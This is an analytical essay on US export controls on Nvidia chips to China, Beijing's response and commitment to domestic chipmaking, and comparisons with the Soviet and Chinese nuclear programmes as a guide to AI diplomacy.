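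After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, the two governments traded concessions. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November 2025, and China suspended its October restrictions, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025). China also suspended the December 2024 ban. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) adds that China agreed to issue general licences for several minerals, effectively removing controls dating from 2023.

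Chinese retaliation thus got an American restriction lifted, at least for a while, in a bargain that did not cover China's own chip programme. A government can retaliate when a foreign measure hurts its companies even if it is not determined to replace the foreign product, so the mineral controls are poor evidence of how committed Beijing is to making chips.

### The H20 comes back

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 inference chip to China. This stopped sales and led Nvidia to take a $4.5 billion charge. China had imposed its controls on seven rare earths a few days earlier, so they cannot have been a response to the H20 licence requirement.

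The administration reversed itself in July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to a deal over rare-earth magnets, which suggests that China's mineral supplies helped it regain access to the chip. He also said on television that Washington wanted to sell China enough chips for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

Two weeks later China's internet regulator publicly summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. The regulator cited calls by some members of Congress for exported chips to carry location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In August Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had advised Chinese companies against using the H20, especially for government work. Nvidia then reported H20 sales of only about $50 million in the quarter ending in October.

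Chinese officials may really have feared surveillance. They may also have objected to a sales pitch about addiction, or seen a chance to win orders for Huawei. Whatever their motives, they had complained for years about being denied American chips and were now discouraging companies from buying one, so Beijing apparently cared more about being allowed to buy the chips than about buying this one.

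### The H200: refused, then rationed

The H200 was a much better offer, since Chinese companies could train large models on it. Trump announced the sales in December 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security made the licensing policy official in January 2026. The offer had many conditions. Exports to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia shipped to American customers for domestic use, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), and the chips had to pass through the United States for testing, where they incurred a 25 per cent tariff. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) also required applicants to list any remote users in China, Russia and several other countries. Washington eventually approved ten Chinese buyers.

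Chinese customs agents and officials blocked most of the purchases that same month. Nvidia became the first party to the sales to publicly confirm restrictions when it stated in an August filing with American regulators that the Chinese government had restricted sales of some H200 products, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Companies risk penalties if they mislead investors in such a filing, so it is firmer evidence than an anonymous account, but it does not explain Beijing's reasons.

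By then the block had eased slightly. In July, Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?*, citing one unnamed source, that China would let selected companies, including Alibaba, buy limited numbers of the chips. The technology publication The Information also named ByteDance and DeepSeek. Buyers would have to explain why Chinese chips would not meet their needs, and China might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total. Analysts thought officials wanted to ease a shortage of chips for training while domestic manufacturers caught up.

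In early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, two people told Reuters in a report carried by Channel NewsAsia. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. More chips were getting in through intermediaries. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) on the mainland, about three times as much as a year earlier.

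Nvidia's accounts provide a rough check on these numbers. In the three months to 25 October, the company sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. Before the shortage, an eight-chip server cost about $37,500 per chip, so $2.4 billion would buy around 64,000 chips. This is consistent with about half a dozen companies receiving 10,000 each. It would not account for the Hong Kong stockpile, most of which Nvidia must have sold earlier or had not yet counted as sold.

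On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The permanent chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier over a personal scandal that led members of Congress to question Nvidia's dealings with China. He returned on 23 November, and in early December he told Congress that he still favoured selling to China within limits. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, pointed out that China had largely refused the H200s before Nvidia stopped shipping them.

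| Date | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| July–August 2025 | China's internet regulator summons Nvidia over the H20 | Officials advise companies not to use it |
| January 2026 | Washington opens H200 licensing | Chinese customs blocks the chip and officials warn companies off |
| July 2026 | | Beijing agrees to let a few companies buy limited numbers |
| August 2026 | Nvidia states that the Chinese government has restricted sales | |
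| November 2026 | Nvidia reports $2.4 billion of Hopper sales, then ends shipments | 600,000 H200s wait in Hong Kong |

The refusal is evidence that the Chinese government cared enough about its own chipmakers to make its internet companies go without a better product. Two million orders from some of the country's most important firms were at stake. A government that wanted only the best available computing power would have let the American chips in. The theory behind the sale was that these chips would weaken China's drive to make its own. Beijing seems to have accepted that theory and kept the chips out for that reason.

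Distrust could have produced the same decision. The US government had banned sales of the H20 and then allowed them again within about three months, so a Chinese official had good reason to expect that the same president or a later one would cut off the H200. Building a factory or data centre around such a supplier is risky. The events of November would have confirmed the official's fears, but they don't show how Beijing would have treated a reliable supply of chips. The United States would find it hard to offer one, since any president can revoke a licence.

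Beijing's partial acceptance in July was probably due to the shortage of chips at home. The American terms had not improved. If anything they had become stricter, because BIS (2026) had reminded exporters in guidance at the end of May that Chinese companies' foreign branches needed licences too. Chinese officials reportedly let in chips for training, where domestic products were weakest, and told companies to use domestic chips for inference, where they were closer to good enough. The government seems willing to depend on foreign suppliers for a while if it must, provided that its own manufacturers keep most of their market. It remained committed to a domestic industry but was willing to negotiate how quickly it excluded foreign chips, at least with its own companies.

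### Renting abroad

Chinese internet companies had also been renting more and more American computing power abroad since 2022, mostly in South-east Asia. In The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas centres supply roughly 30 per cent of the AI computing available to Chinese firms. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the share at a quarter by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

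Chinese laboratories seem to have used some of this capacity for their best work. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on X in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which succeeded Hopper and which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. A social media post is weak evidence, and the claim would not prove smuggling even if it were true, since a company could rent Blackwells abroad without breaking American rules.

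Renting computing power abroad suited Chinese companies better than it suited the policy of self-reliance. Training a model in Malaysia on Nvidia chips brings no business to Huawei or SMIC, and Washington could block such training with a new regulation. The Chinese government nonetheless appears to have tolerated the practice for four years, perhaps because it wanted good Chinese models as well as Chinese chips.

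BIS issued that regulation on 16 November 2026. It requires licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale, and for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials saw a high risk of diversion to China. Customers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The National Law Review also describes an exclusion for computing used only to run commercial recommendation systems, the software that picks the next video or product to show a customer. ByteDance could use this exclusion for some of its business, but not to train a general-purpose model.

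The rule cut off rented American chips and also made some of their Chinese replacements harder to manufacture. American rules presume that certain chips made with advanced processes are restricted AI chips unless someone shows otherwise. BIS removed two ways for foundries to overcome this presumption when the designer is Chinese. Reuters reported in November that TSMC had suspended some advanced orders and steered Chinese designers towards its 28- and 40-nanometre processes.

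China's Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted with its rule restricting remote access to advanced chips, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion. Trump and Xi then met, and a week after the threat Beijing extended the suspension of its mineral ban, but only until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg in an article published by NDTV that China needed to stop the spiral of new controls, and that reimposing its own on rare earths would wreck the trade truce. Threatening to cut off minerals is useful to Beijing, but carrying out the threat would also hurt China.

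### Where the companies' money went

The effects on Chinese AI companies came quickly. Z.ai fell behind schedule on its next main model. Moonshot warned that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance.

The biggest companies then began to change their plans for 2027. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their Nvidia budgets to domestic suppliers, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips, and was considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting them. Alibaba would spend more on its chip unit, T-Head,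 and ByteDance would spend more on chips it designed itself. The companies had not settled the amounts, because they were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule.

These companies had placed large orders for American chips only weeks before, so their change of plan looks like a response to losing a supplier rather than a late decision to support national policy.

The new money may not buy many chips. SMIC was already running at 98 per cent of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest domestic chips, according to Benjamin Ho of Maybank. Wang estimates that Nvidia held 55 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, so domestic chipmakers had a large gap to fill.

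Global Times reports that SMIC's monthly capacity reached the equivalent of 1.12 million eight-inch wafers in September 2026, about 10 per cent more than a year earlier. But this figure covers every kind of chip SMIC makes, most of them much simpler than an AI accelerator. The number of advanced wafers and the share of working chips on each would be far more useful.

Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend processors and can rival Nvidia's 72-processor GB200 system on some measures, Wang says. It costs $8 million, which smaller developers can't afford. It also needs more than five times as many processors as Nvidia's system, and China is short of processors.

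### Did the controls cause the drive?

China began pursuing self-reliance before the United States imposed its controls, which is evidence against the simple claim that the controls caused the pursuit. The cause matters because, if the controls were responsible, Washington might be able to weaken the pursuit by lifting them.

| Year | Chinese measures | American measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Chip outline; first chip fund, 138.7 billion yuan | |
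| 2015 | Made in China 2025 | Refusal to let Intel supply a Chinese supercomputer |
| 2017 | National AI plan | |
| 2018 | | Ban on supplying ZTE |
| 2019 | Second chip fund, 204.1 billion yuan | Huawei put on the Entity List |
| 2022 | | Controls on chips and tools for the whole country |
| 2024 | Third chip fund, 344 billion yuan | Controls on high-bandwidth memory |

The 2014 chip outline came four years before the ZTE ban and eight before the October 2022 rules, so neither measure can have started the drive. Earlier restrictions may have helped start it. Western governments had restricted technology sales to communist countries since the Cold War, and Chinese leaders in 2014 knew that the restrictions might tighten. If the cause was this long experience of dependence, Washington could not undo it by approving the H200.

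The controls may still have made the drive bigger. Each round of the chip fund was larger than the last, by 47 per cent in 2019 and 69 per cent in 2024, and each increase followed new American measures, though the government might have raised more anyway as the industry grew. Washington's 2015 refusal is a clearer example because it blocked one product, the Intel processors meant to upgrade Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. In 2016 China unveiled a faster machine built on Chinese processors. Its designers must have been at work before the refusal, but the refusal gave them a ready customer.

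Chinese companies' chip purchases have not matched the state's plans for self-reliance. Before 2022 Chinese internet companies had little reason to avoid Nvidia and generally did not. Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei had all started making their own AI chips by 2019, but Google was doing the same without any threat of a ban, because a company that buys chips in huge quantities can save money by designing some itself. Nvidia's annual reports put its revenue from China, including Hong Kong, at $7.1 billion in the year to January 2022 and $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025. These totals include graphics cards for games, and some of the goods billed to China may have gone elsewhere, but the increase suggests that companies did not give up on Nvidia when the controls began. They bought the weaker chips that the rules still permitted and rented the ones they could not buy.

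The controls therefore influenced Chinese companies much more than the state's aim. Chinese leaders wanted a domestic chip industry before Washington restricted AI chips, but for years they could not get their own internet companies to rely on it. The American rules helped push those companies toward domestic chips. So did China's customs block in January, which would have been unnecessary if the companies had already preferred domestic chips.

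### Faster substitution or slower AI

Huang argues that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition makes them stronger. A Chinese laboratory that can't buy Nvidia's chips has to adapt its software to Huawei's. Huawei then learns from its customers' complaints and has more money to spend on the next chip. The same engineers might later persuade companies in other countries to buy Chinese systems. Huang has an obvious interest in selling to China, whose AI market he has described as worth $50 billion, but the shift in the 2027 budgets and SMIC's work for Huawei after 2020 are both real examples of this effect.

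Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, thinks selling American chips to China would help it without changing its plans. "They are determined to develop their native chip industry one way or another," he wrote in January 2026. Building that industry will take years, and American chips would help China's AI companies in the meantime. Amodei has a commercial interest in the matter, since Anthropic competes with those companies.

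Huang and Amodei disagree about what China would do if it could buy chips freely. Huang thinks good foreign chips would take orders and attention away from domestic ones, while Amodei expects the Chinese state to build its industry in any case. The H200 episode supports Amodei's view of the state, because officials refused to let foreign chips take over the market, but it also supports Huang's view of the companies, which ordered Nvidia's products by the million whenever they could. Huang's policy needs both the companies and the state to cooperate, and the state can block imports.

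There is good evidence that the controls slow Chinese AI in the short run. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the new rule "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's chief executive said the company might lower its long-term target for data centres. Executives may exaggerate to lower investors' expectations or to win government help, but unnamed sources also told Reuters that Chinese cloud companies' total AI investment would slow and that Tencent would spend less in 2027 than in 2026. Even Global Times, a party newspaper that usually stresses Chinese success, quoted the telecommunications analyst Xiang Ligang as saying the gap between the best Chinese and American models could last "for quite some time". He thought China could still do well at making AI cheap and widely available.

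Chinese companies' computing power could keep growing, though more slowly, even if they lost every overseas chip. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress projected that their overseas computing would grow from the equivalent of one million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. If those amounts are a quarter and a third of the total, as the institute estimated separately, computing inside China would grow from about 3 million to 5.6 million. Computing inside China at the end of 2027 would then exceed the companies' total, at home and overseas, a year earlier. The domestic forecast may not hold, however, because it presumably included some imports from Nvidia and some chips from TSMC.

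The long-run effect of export controls depends on how many chips China can manufacture. Controls on finished accelerators create demand for Chinese ones, but controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many China can produce. American officials who want to slow China down therefore emphasize the equipment controls. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told senators in June that these were crucial to keeping the American lead. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would press the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their own controls on the equipment.

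China can also respond to those controls by building the machines itself, but that takes much longer than moving spending from Nvidia to Huawei. If it succeeds, the restrictions will have given Washington some years but also created a complete rival industry. An adviser to the Chinese government on AI policy, speaking anonymously, told The Straits Times that he preferred to see the curbs as a "window period to grow ourselves". He admitted that Chinese chips were still behind.

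## Where the Soviet and Chinese cases match and where they differ

Stalin and Xi both responded to an American technological lead with a state effort to catch up. The table compares the two efforts on nine features. Its last column shows whether each feature makes China's commitment stronger or weaker than Stalin's commitment to the bomb, or only different in kind.

| Feature | Soviet bomb | Chinese chips and AI | China's commitment by comparison |
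|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | First claim on money, people and materials | High, but alongside other national goals | Weaker |
| Fear of coercion | American nuclear monopoly | Cut-offs of chips and machines | Stronger for chips, weaker for superintelligence |
| Secrecy | The whole project | Some laboratories, but not the aims | Only different |
| Learning from the leader | Stolen bomb design | Purchases, recruitment and copying | Only different |
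| Tolerance of cost | Huge spending in a ruined country | Waste and slower AI in a much richer one | Weaker, on the evidence so far |
| What is being built | One weapon with a clear test | A general technology that improves by degrees | Stronger for AI in general, weaker for any given level |
| Builders | State monopoly | Mostly competing firms | Only different |
| Foreign supply | None | American chips, bought or rented | Weaker |
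| Proof that it works | Hiroshima | None for superintelligence | Weaker for superintelligence |

### Priority, fear and cost

Stalin let the bomb project take what it needed from the rest of the economy. China's published plans don't give chips or AI that priority, and companies such as Alibaba must pay for their own accelerators. Chipmaking seems to rank above AI models, since officials kept Nvidia's H200 chip out of the country when Chinese laboratories badly wanted it. The project to build an EUV lithography machine may have the priority Stalin gave the bomb, but it is only one part of China's effort.

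Stalin feared that Washington would use its atomic monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement, whereas Chinese leaders fear that Washington will cut off their access to technology, as it has already done several times. The popular Chinese term for this danger is *qia bozi*, or being seized by the throat. Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023) describes a growing "never again" mentality under Xi, which some Chinese link to the "century of humiliation" that began in the 1840s, when foreign powers forced concessions on the country. Xi has also cited China's capacity for technological breakthroughs as proof that its political system is superior. Imported chips could not provide that proof, even if the supply were reliable, so this motive makes the commitment to domestic chips harder to bargain away.

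Losing a race to superintelligence might frighten Beijing less than the American bomb frightened Stalin, because China already has nuclear weapons. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon, who wrote the bargaining theory of war, says he thinks AGI is unlikely to give a country a perfect defence or let it destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a single strike. If he is right, even a country far ahead in AI could not safely invade China. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. A Chinese leader who thought Fearon was wrong could be as worried as Stalin was.

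China has not had to make sacrifices for chips on the scale that Stalin accepted for the bomb. The three rounds of its chip fund total about 687 billion yuan over ten years, roughly 0.5 per cent of China's GDP in 2024 alone. Local subsidies, tax breaks and company spending would add a lot more. The heaviest burden so far has probably fallen on the AI companies that have had to use weaker chips. Beijing may be willing to make much larger sacrifices, but it has not yet had to.

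### Secrecy and borrowed technology

The Soviet government hid its whole bomb project. China's government announces its aims and hides some of the work, while DeepSeek and other companies give finished models away. Secrecy is a poor sign of commitment, because a government may hide a project only to protect it from interference. For example, the engineers in Shenzhen use restricted foreign parts, and Western governments would presumably try to stop the sales if they knew who the sellers were.

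Outsiders may find AI even harder to judge than a weapons programme. Sarah Kreps, a contributor to the 2025 collection, writes that progress in AI lies in data, code and private computing clusters, so rivals have no equivalent of missiles to count.

Both governments learned from those ahead of them, sometimes by theft. Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow a description of the American bomb. Dutch intelligence warned in April 2025 that China had used "extensive espionage programmes" to obtain Western technology, according to Reuters. ASML won an $845 million judgment in 2019 against a former engineer it accused of stealing trade secrets. The engineer filed for bankruptcy and, court documents show, still operates in Beijing with government support.

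Copying strengthens a state's commitment to a project by making it cheaper. In the invented example of a state choosing between joint control and its own weapon, suppose that stolen designs cut the cost of building from 30 to 10. Building is then worth 80 instead of 60, and the state would accept joint control only if it were certain that its rival would keep its word. This applies to both cases, so it does not make China more committed than the Soviet Union was.

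A stolen bomb design stays useful for decades, but a chipmaker that copies its rival's current machine may fall behind again when the next one comes out. China therefore keeps buying foreign machines while it copies them. A source told Reuters in 2026 that China had started producing its own immersion lithography machines, an advanced kind of deep-ultraviolet tool. In the first half of that year, ASML still made about 16 per cent of its net sales in China, where chipmakers were buying large numbers of its less advanced machines.

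### One weapon or a general technology

Soviet scientists knew they had succeeded when they tested their bomb on 29 August 1949, but China will have no single moment of success in AI because the technology improves gradually. Klyman and Piliero add that the advantages of AI, unlike those of nuclear weapons, don't level off.

They also point out that a country can run nuclear power stations without producing bomb-grade uranium, so inspectors can check for it. AI has no such dividing line, since a model that helps a chemist find a drug might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. A country can give up the bomb and keep its power stations, but China could hardly give up AI without also giving up better factories and hospitals. Its commitment to AI in general is therefore stronger than a commitment to one weapon. But Beijing can reconsider how far and how fast to go with each generation of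 models, so it is less committed to any particular level of AI.

Chinese AI development depends less on the state than the Soviet bomb project did. Work on the bomb would have stopped if Stalin had cancelled it, whereas Alibaba and DeepSeek would still have customers and competitors if Xi cancelled every AI subsidy. Companies also dominate the field worldwide. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments built two.

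Competition makes Chinese AI hard to stop, but that is different from a state being committed to it. The companies can want chips that the government refuses, as happened with the H200.

Nobody would have sold Stalin a bomb, so he had to build one or do without. Chinese companies could buy foreign chips for decades, and they were still buying and renting American accelerators in 2026. A government with a tolerable substitute has less need to hurry, so China's commitment is weaker than Stalin's, at least in pace. Each time American export controls close off another chip or data centre, this difference shrinks slightly.

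By 20 August 1945 Stalin knew that an atomic bomb worked, what it did to a city and roughly what the Americans had spent. Chinese lithography engineers similarly know that the machines they are trying to build are possible, because ASML has built them. But nobody has shown that superintelligence is possible, and experts disagree even about when AI will match people. In the 2025 collection, Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, while Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away.

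A government that doubts it will succeed has more reason to consider an offer of joint control. If the chance of success in the invented example falls from 0.9 to 0.5, building is worth only 20, and the state would accept the offer at a trust level of about 0.54 instead of 0.85. But the doubt could disappear quickly. Stalin ordered his crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima, and a convincing American demonstration of superintelligence might have a similar effect on Beijing.

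### Two Bombs, One Satellite

Chinese leaders have their own precedent in the programmes that gave China its first nuclear weapons, missiles and satellite, officially known since 1999 as "Two Bombs, One Satellite". The Chinese word translated as "bomb", *dan*, also covers missiles, so English accounts differ on what the two bombs were. China tested an atomic bomb on 16 October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and launched a satellite in April 1970.

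Xi cited the precedent in April 2018, soon after Washington barred American companies from supplying ZTE. The state broadcaster CGTN reported that he was visiting two technology companies in Wuhan, one of them a chipmaker. Axios' *China sounds alarm on tech self-reliance* (2018) quotes a translation in which he said China had "tightened our belts, gritted our teeth" to build the bombs and the satellite, and now had to do the same for technology. In a longer version from state television, which appears in Sinocism's *Cast Aside Illusions And Rely On Ourselves*, Xi credited the earlier success to the socialist system's ability to concentrate its forces on big tasks.

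In 2022 Xi urged officials to use the whole-nation system to make breakthroughs in core technology. Time connected this system with the nuclear and space programmes, though the reporter, not Xi, may have made that connection. That September Global Times (2022) quoted a technology analyst, Fu Liang, on why lithography needed such a system. He said that small firms had neither the capital nor the research ability, and that only the government could mobilise the whole industrial chain to prove that the technology worked.

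The history is less encouraging for chips than Xi's speech suggests. China first included semiconductors in its state plans in 1956, according to the Hoover Institution. Its planned economy produced a bomb by 1964 but did not produce a competitive chip industry for decades afterwards. A bomb has one customer, who will pay almost anything for it, while a chip factory has to make millions of good chips at a price buyers will accept, and then start again with a better process.

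### A supplier that withdrew

Shen and Xia (2012) point out in *Between Aid and Restriction* that Chinese histories of the bomb concentrate on what the country did alone after Moscow broke its promises. Before that, China had a great deal of Soviet help. In 1954 Khrushchev agreed to help China with peaceful nuclear energy because he wanted Mao's support in the struggle to succeed Stalin. Mao meant from the outset to use this help for weapons. In October 1957, after Mao had again backed him against rivals, Khrushchev promised equipment for enriching uranium and a teaching model of an atomic bomb, with blueprints.

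Soviet help to China had limits. Soviet specialists could lecture only on a 1951 bomb design, and the R-2 missiles sent for training had already left service in the Soviet Union. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of China's weapons research, complained that Moscow wanted China to copy outdated equipment while keeping the latest for itself.

In 1958 China shelled Jinmen, an island held by Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. Khrushchev began to fear that Mao would drag him into a war with the United States. Soviet guards kept the teaching model of an atomic bomb meant for China in sealed railway cars for months while officials found fault with the storeroom the Chinese had built for it. On 20 June 1959 Moscow wrote that it was holding the model back to protect its test-ban talks with Washington and London. By 23 August 1960 all the Soviet nuclear specialists had gone home. Of the thirty industrial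 projects Moscow had promised, nine were complete that September. Another nine had to close because they lacked Soviet equipment and materials.

China named its bomb project 596, after June 1959. Premier Zhou Enlai planned on eight years, but China tested its first bomb after little more than five. Shen and Xia conclude that the Soviet withdrawal may have slowed the programme considerably but did not weaken Mao's determination, and may have strengthened it. They quote a Soviet embassy official who later called the broken promise a "blunder", because it came too late to stop China and left Moscow with no leverage.

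Shen and Xia argue that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without Soviet aid. The uranium for that bomb came from a plant at Lanzhou, where Soviet specialists were installing equipment until July 1960. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* argues that the aid hindered China in the longer term, but Shen and Xia's argument is more convincing.

China's position on chips resembles Mao's bomb program, which lost its foreign supplier, more closely than it resembles Stalin's. Mao had said by January 1955 that he intended to build a bomb, more than four years before Moscow began to withdraw its help, just as China published its chip outline years before the broad American controls. Both suppliers had refused China some things before these cutbacks. Shen and Xia cite an account by Stalin's envoy that in 1949 Stalin turned down a request from Mao's deputy to tour Soviet nuclear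 installations. In both cases the supplier sold China older or weaker products, China learned from them, and the supplier cut back sales after China had built up some industry of its own.

The main difference is that Moscow was China's ally and was helping it build whole factories, while American companies mostly sold it finished chips and tools. Khrushchev also ended nearly all of his help within about a year. Washington has tightened its controls in stages and sometimes loosened them, so Chinese companies have always had something left to buy. Beijing therefore still has a reason to bargain with its supplier, whereas Mao had little reason to do so after 1960.

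Mao's case also provides better evidence than Stalin's on whether a country would accept a substitute for its own bomb, because Mao was offered one. Stalin hinted at nuclear protection for China in 1950, and the Soviet Union offered it publicly during the 1958 crisis. Mao still wanted his own bomb. When Moscow asked in 1959 what China thought about the spread of nuclear weapons, Beijing replied that it expected the promised equipment. Mao may have doubted that Moscow would risk a war for him, so distrust could again explain why he would not rely on Soviet protection. His colleagues were also less united than the later speeches imply. In 1961 and 1962, after a terrible famine, senior officials argued over whether to continue the programme.

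China's public diplomacy did not reveal its intentions. Until the late 1950s, the country supported Soviet disarmament proposals while working towards a bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations*.

Once Mao had the bomb, he did not try to match the American or Soviet arsenal. He saw little point in "a beggar competing with a king over treasures" (quoted in *The Bomb Is Back*, China Books Review, 2026). China's leaders today could likewise insist on having their own chips and good models without insisting on reaching superintelligence first. But Mao's restraint owed a lot to China's poverty, and the country has been enlarging its arsenal now that it can afford to.

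### What scholars say about the nuclear analogy

Hatz's review collects several objections that critics raise to nuclear analogies for AI. AI has uses across the whole economy and is hard to detect. Private companies do much of the work, experts disagree about the dangers, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably. Scholars also tend to avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race, although they accept that there could be one in military AI.

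Even the comparison between chips and uranium is limited. Chips give off no radiation for an inspector to detect. Once a company releases a trained model's weights, other people can run the model without repeating the training, and nuclear materials have no equivalent. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the 2025 collection, think traditional arms control suits AI badly because military and civilian systems are often functionally identical, and inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart.

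Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when the technologies differ, because people can learn what not to try from a failed policy. Much of the criticism is directed at proposals to copy nuclear institutions, such as an International Atomic Energy Agency for AI. Comparing how committed two governments were requires less similarity between the technologies, because governments can be equally determined to get very different things.

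A more serious problem for such a comparison is that there are few cases. Nobody can know what Stalin would have done in 1945 if he had received Stimson's offer. Stalin and Mao also both finished their bombs, while Sweden and South Korea stopped their programmes, so anyone who looks only at the Soviet and Chinese cases will probably overestimate how often such programmes survive.

### The "Manhattan Project" label

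Technically, China's EUV project is closer to Kurchatov's bomb project than to the Manhattan Project. The Shenzhen team is copying a machine that ASML already sells for around $250 million, and Kurchatov's team largely copied the Nagasaki bomb. The Americans were building something that nobody had built before, and they feared that Germany would do it first. People familiar with the EUV project described it to Reuters as China's version of the Manhattan Project, which it does resemble in its state control, strict secrecy and teams that know little about one another's tasks.

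The Chinese project is probably much smaller too, since Reuters' sources mentioned thousands of engineers, while Stalin's programme had more than 600,000 workers, mostly miners and builders. A lithography machine also has to print good chips reliably for years, not just work once, and many of those chips will go into phones and other ordinary products.

The Shenzhen project is not evidence of a secret Chinese crash programme for superintelligence, though the label could mislead people into thinking one exists.

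## Whether commitment makes early engagement futile

The argument that talking to a committed rival is pointless has three steps:

1. The rival will build the technology whatever anyone offers it.
2. Talking to the rival is worth the trouble only if it can change whether the rival builds.
3. So talking to the rival is futile.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Most of the evidence about Stalin and China bears on the first premise, but the second is much weaker and easier to overlook.

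### Whether the rival will build anyway

The first premise is probably true of Stalin and the bomb. In China's case, there is good evidence for it on domestic chips, fairly good evidence on competitive AI models, and little on superintelligence.

A government that is committed to building a weapon still has to decide how many to make, where to test them, how to guard them and whether to help other countries get them. A rival may be able to influence any of those decisions.

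A government considering an approach to its rival also can't be sure that the rival is committed. Suppose that making the approach does 1 unit of harm and that success would bring 50 units of benefit. The approach is then worth making if its chance of success is above 2 per cent, so even a very pessimistic government should try. If the approach does 10 units of harm, the chance has to exceed 20 per cent. The harm can be substantial. Stimson admitted that his proposal might help Moscow get a bomb sooner, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that attempts at cooperation can bring strategic, diplomatic, political and technological losses.

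### What the talks are for

The second premise holds for talks aimed at getting a state to give up a capability or put it under joint control. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have managed the world's uranium, which it could not have done without Soviet participation. If the Soviet Union was certain to refuse, the negotiations could produce little except a record of who was to blame.

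A committed rival may still accept a cap on its forces. *The Path to AI Arms Control* lists several agreements under which Washington and Moscow limited their forces without giving them up, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defences. Each government expected the other to answer a bigger defence with more missiles, so both could save money and reduce the danger by limiting their defences.

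Such limits last only if each side can count what the other has and both still want the bargain. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that rebuilding the old treaty system is unlikely to work now that there are three nuclear "peers".

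The second premise is false for talks about specific risks. A hotline for reporting nuclear accidents is useful because both countries have nuclear weapons, even if neither will disarm.

| What the talks ask for | Can they succeed if both sides keep building? | Cold War example |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up the weapon or sharing control of it | No | Baruch Plan |
| Capping some forces | Sometimes | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty |
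| Keeping the weapon from other countries | Yes | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Restricting tests or reporting accidents | Yes | Limited Test Ban Treaty, hotline |

Talks can also prepare for an agreement that is not possible today. The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Better verification could help if a rival refuses limits only because it distrusts the other side.

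### The value of a warning

In the invented example of a state choosing between its own weapon and joint control, building the weapon is worth 60 and joint control is worth 130p − 50, where p is the chance that the rival keeps its word. Now suppose there is also a warning arrangement, under which each side promptly tells the other about dangerous accidents. It brings each side a benefit of 5 and a burden of 1 in staff, equipment and embarrassment.

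The warning arrangement raises the payoff for a state that builds now from 60 to 64 (60 + 5 − 1). For a state that trusts its rival at p = 0.9 and chooses joint control, it raises the payoff from 67 to 71 (67 + 5 − 1). Each gains 4, so each should accept the arrangement, whatever it has decided about the weapon.

In practice, the benefit would not always be 5. If neither side had a weapon, there would be few accidents to report, and the arrangement might not be worthwhile. A warning is probably most valuable between two states that are both determined to build.

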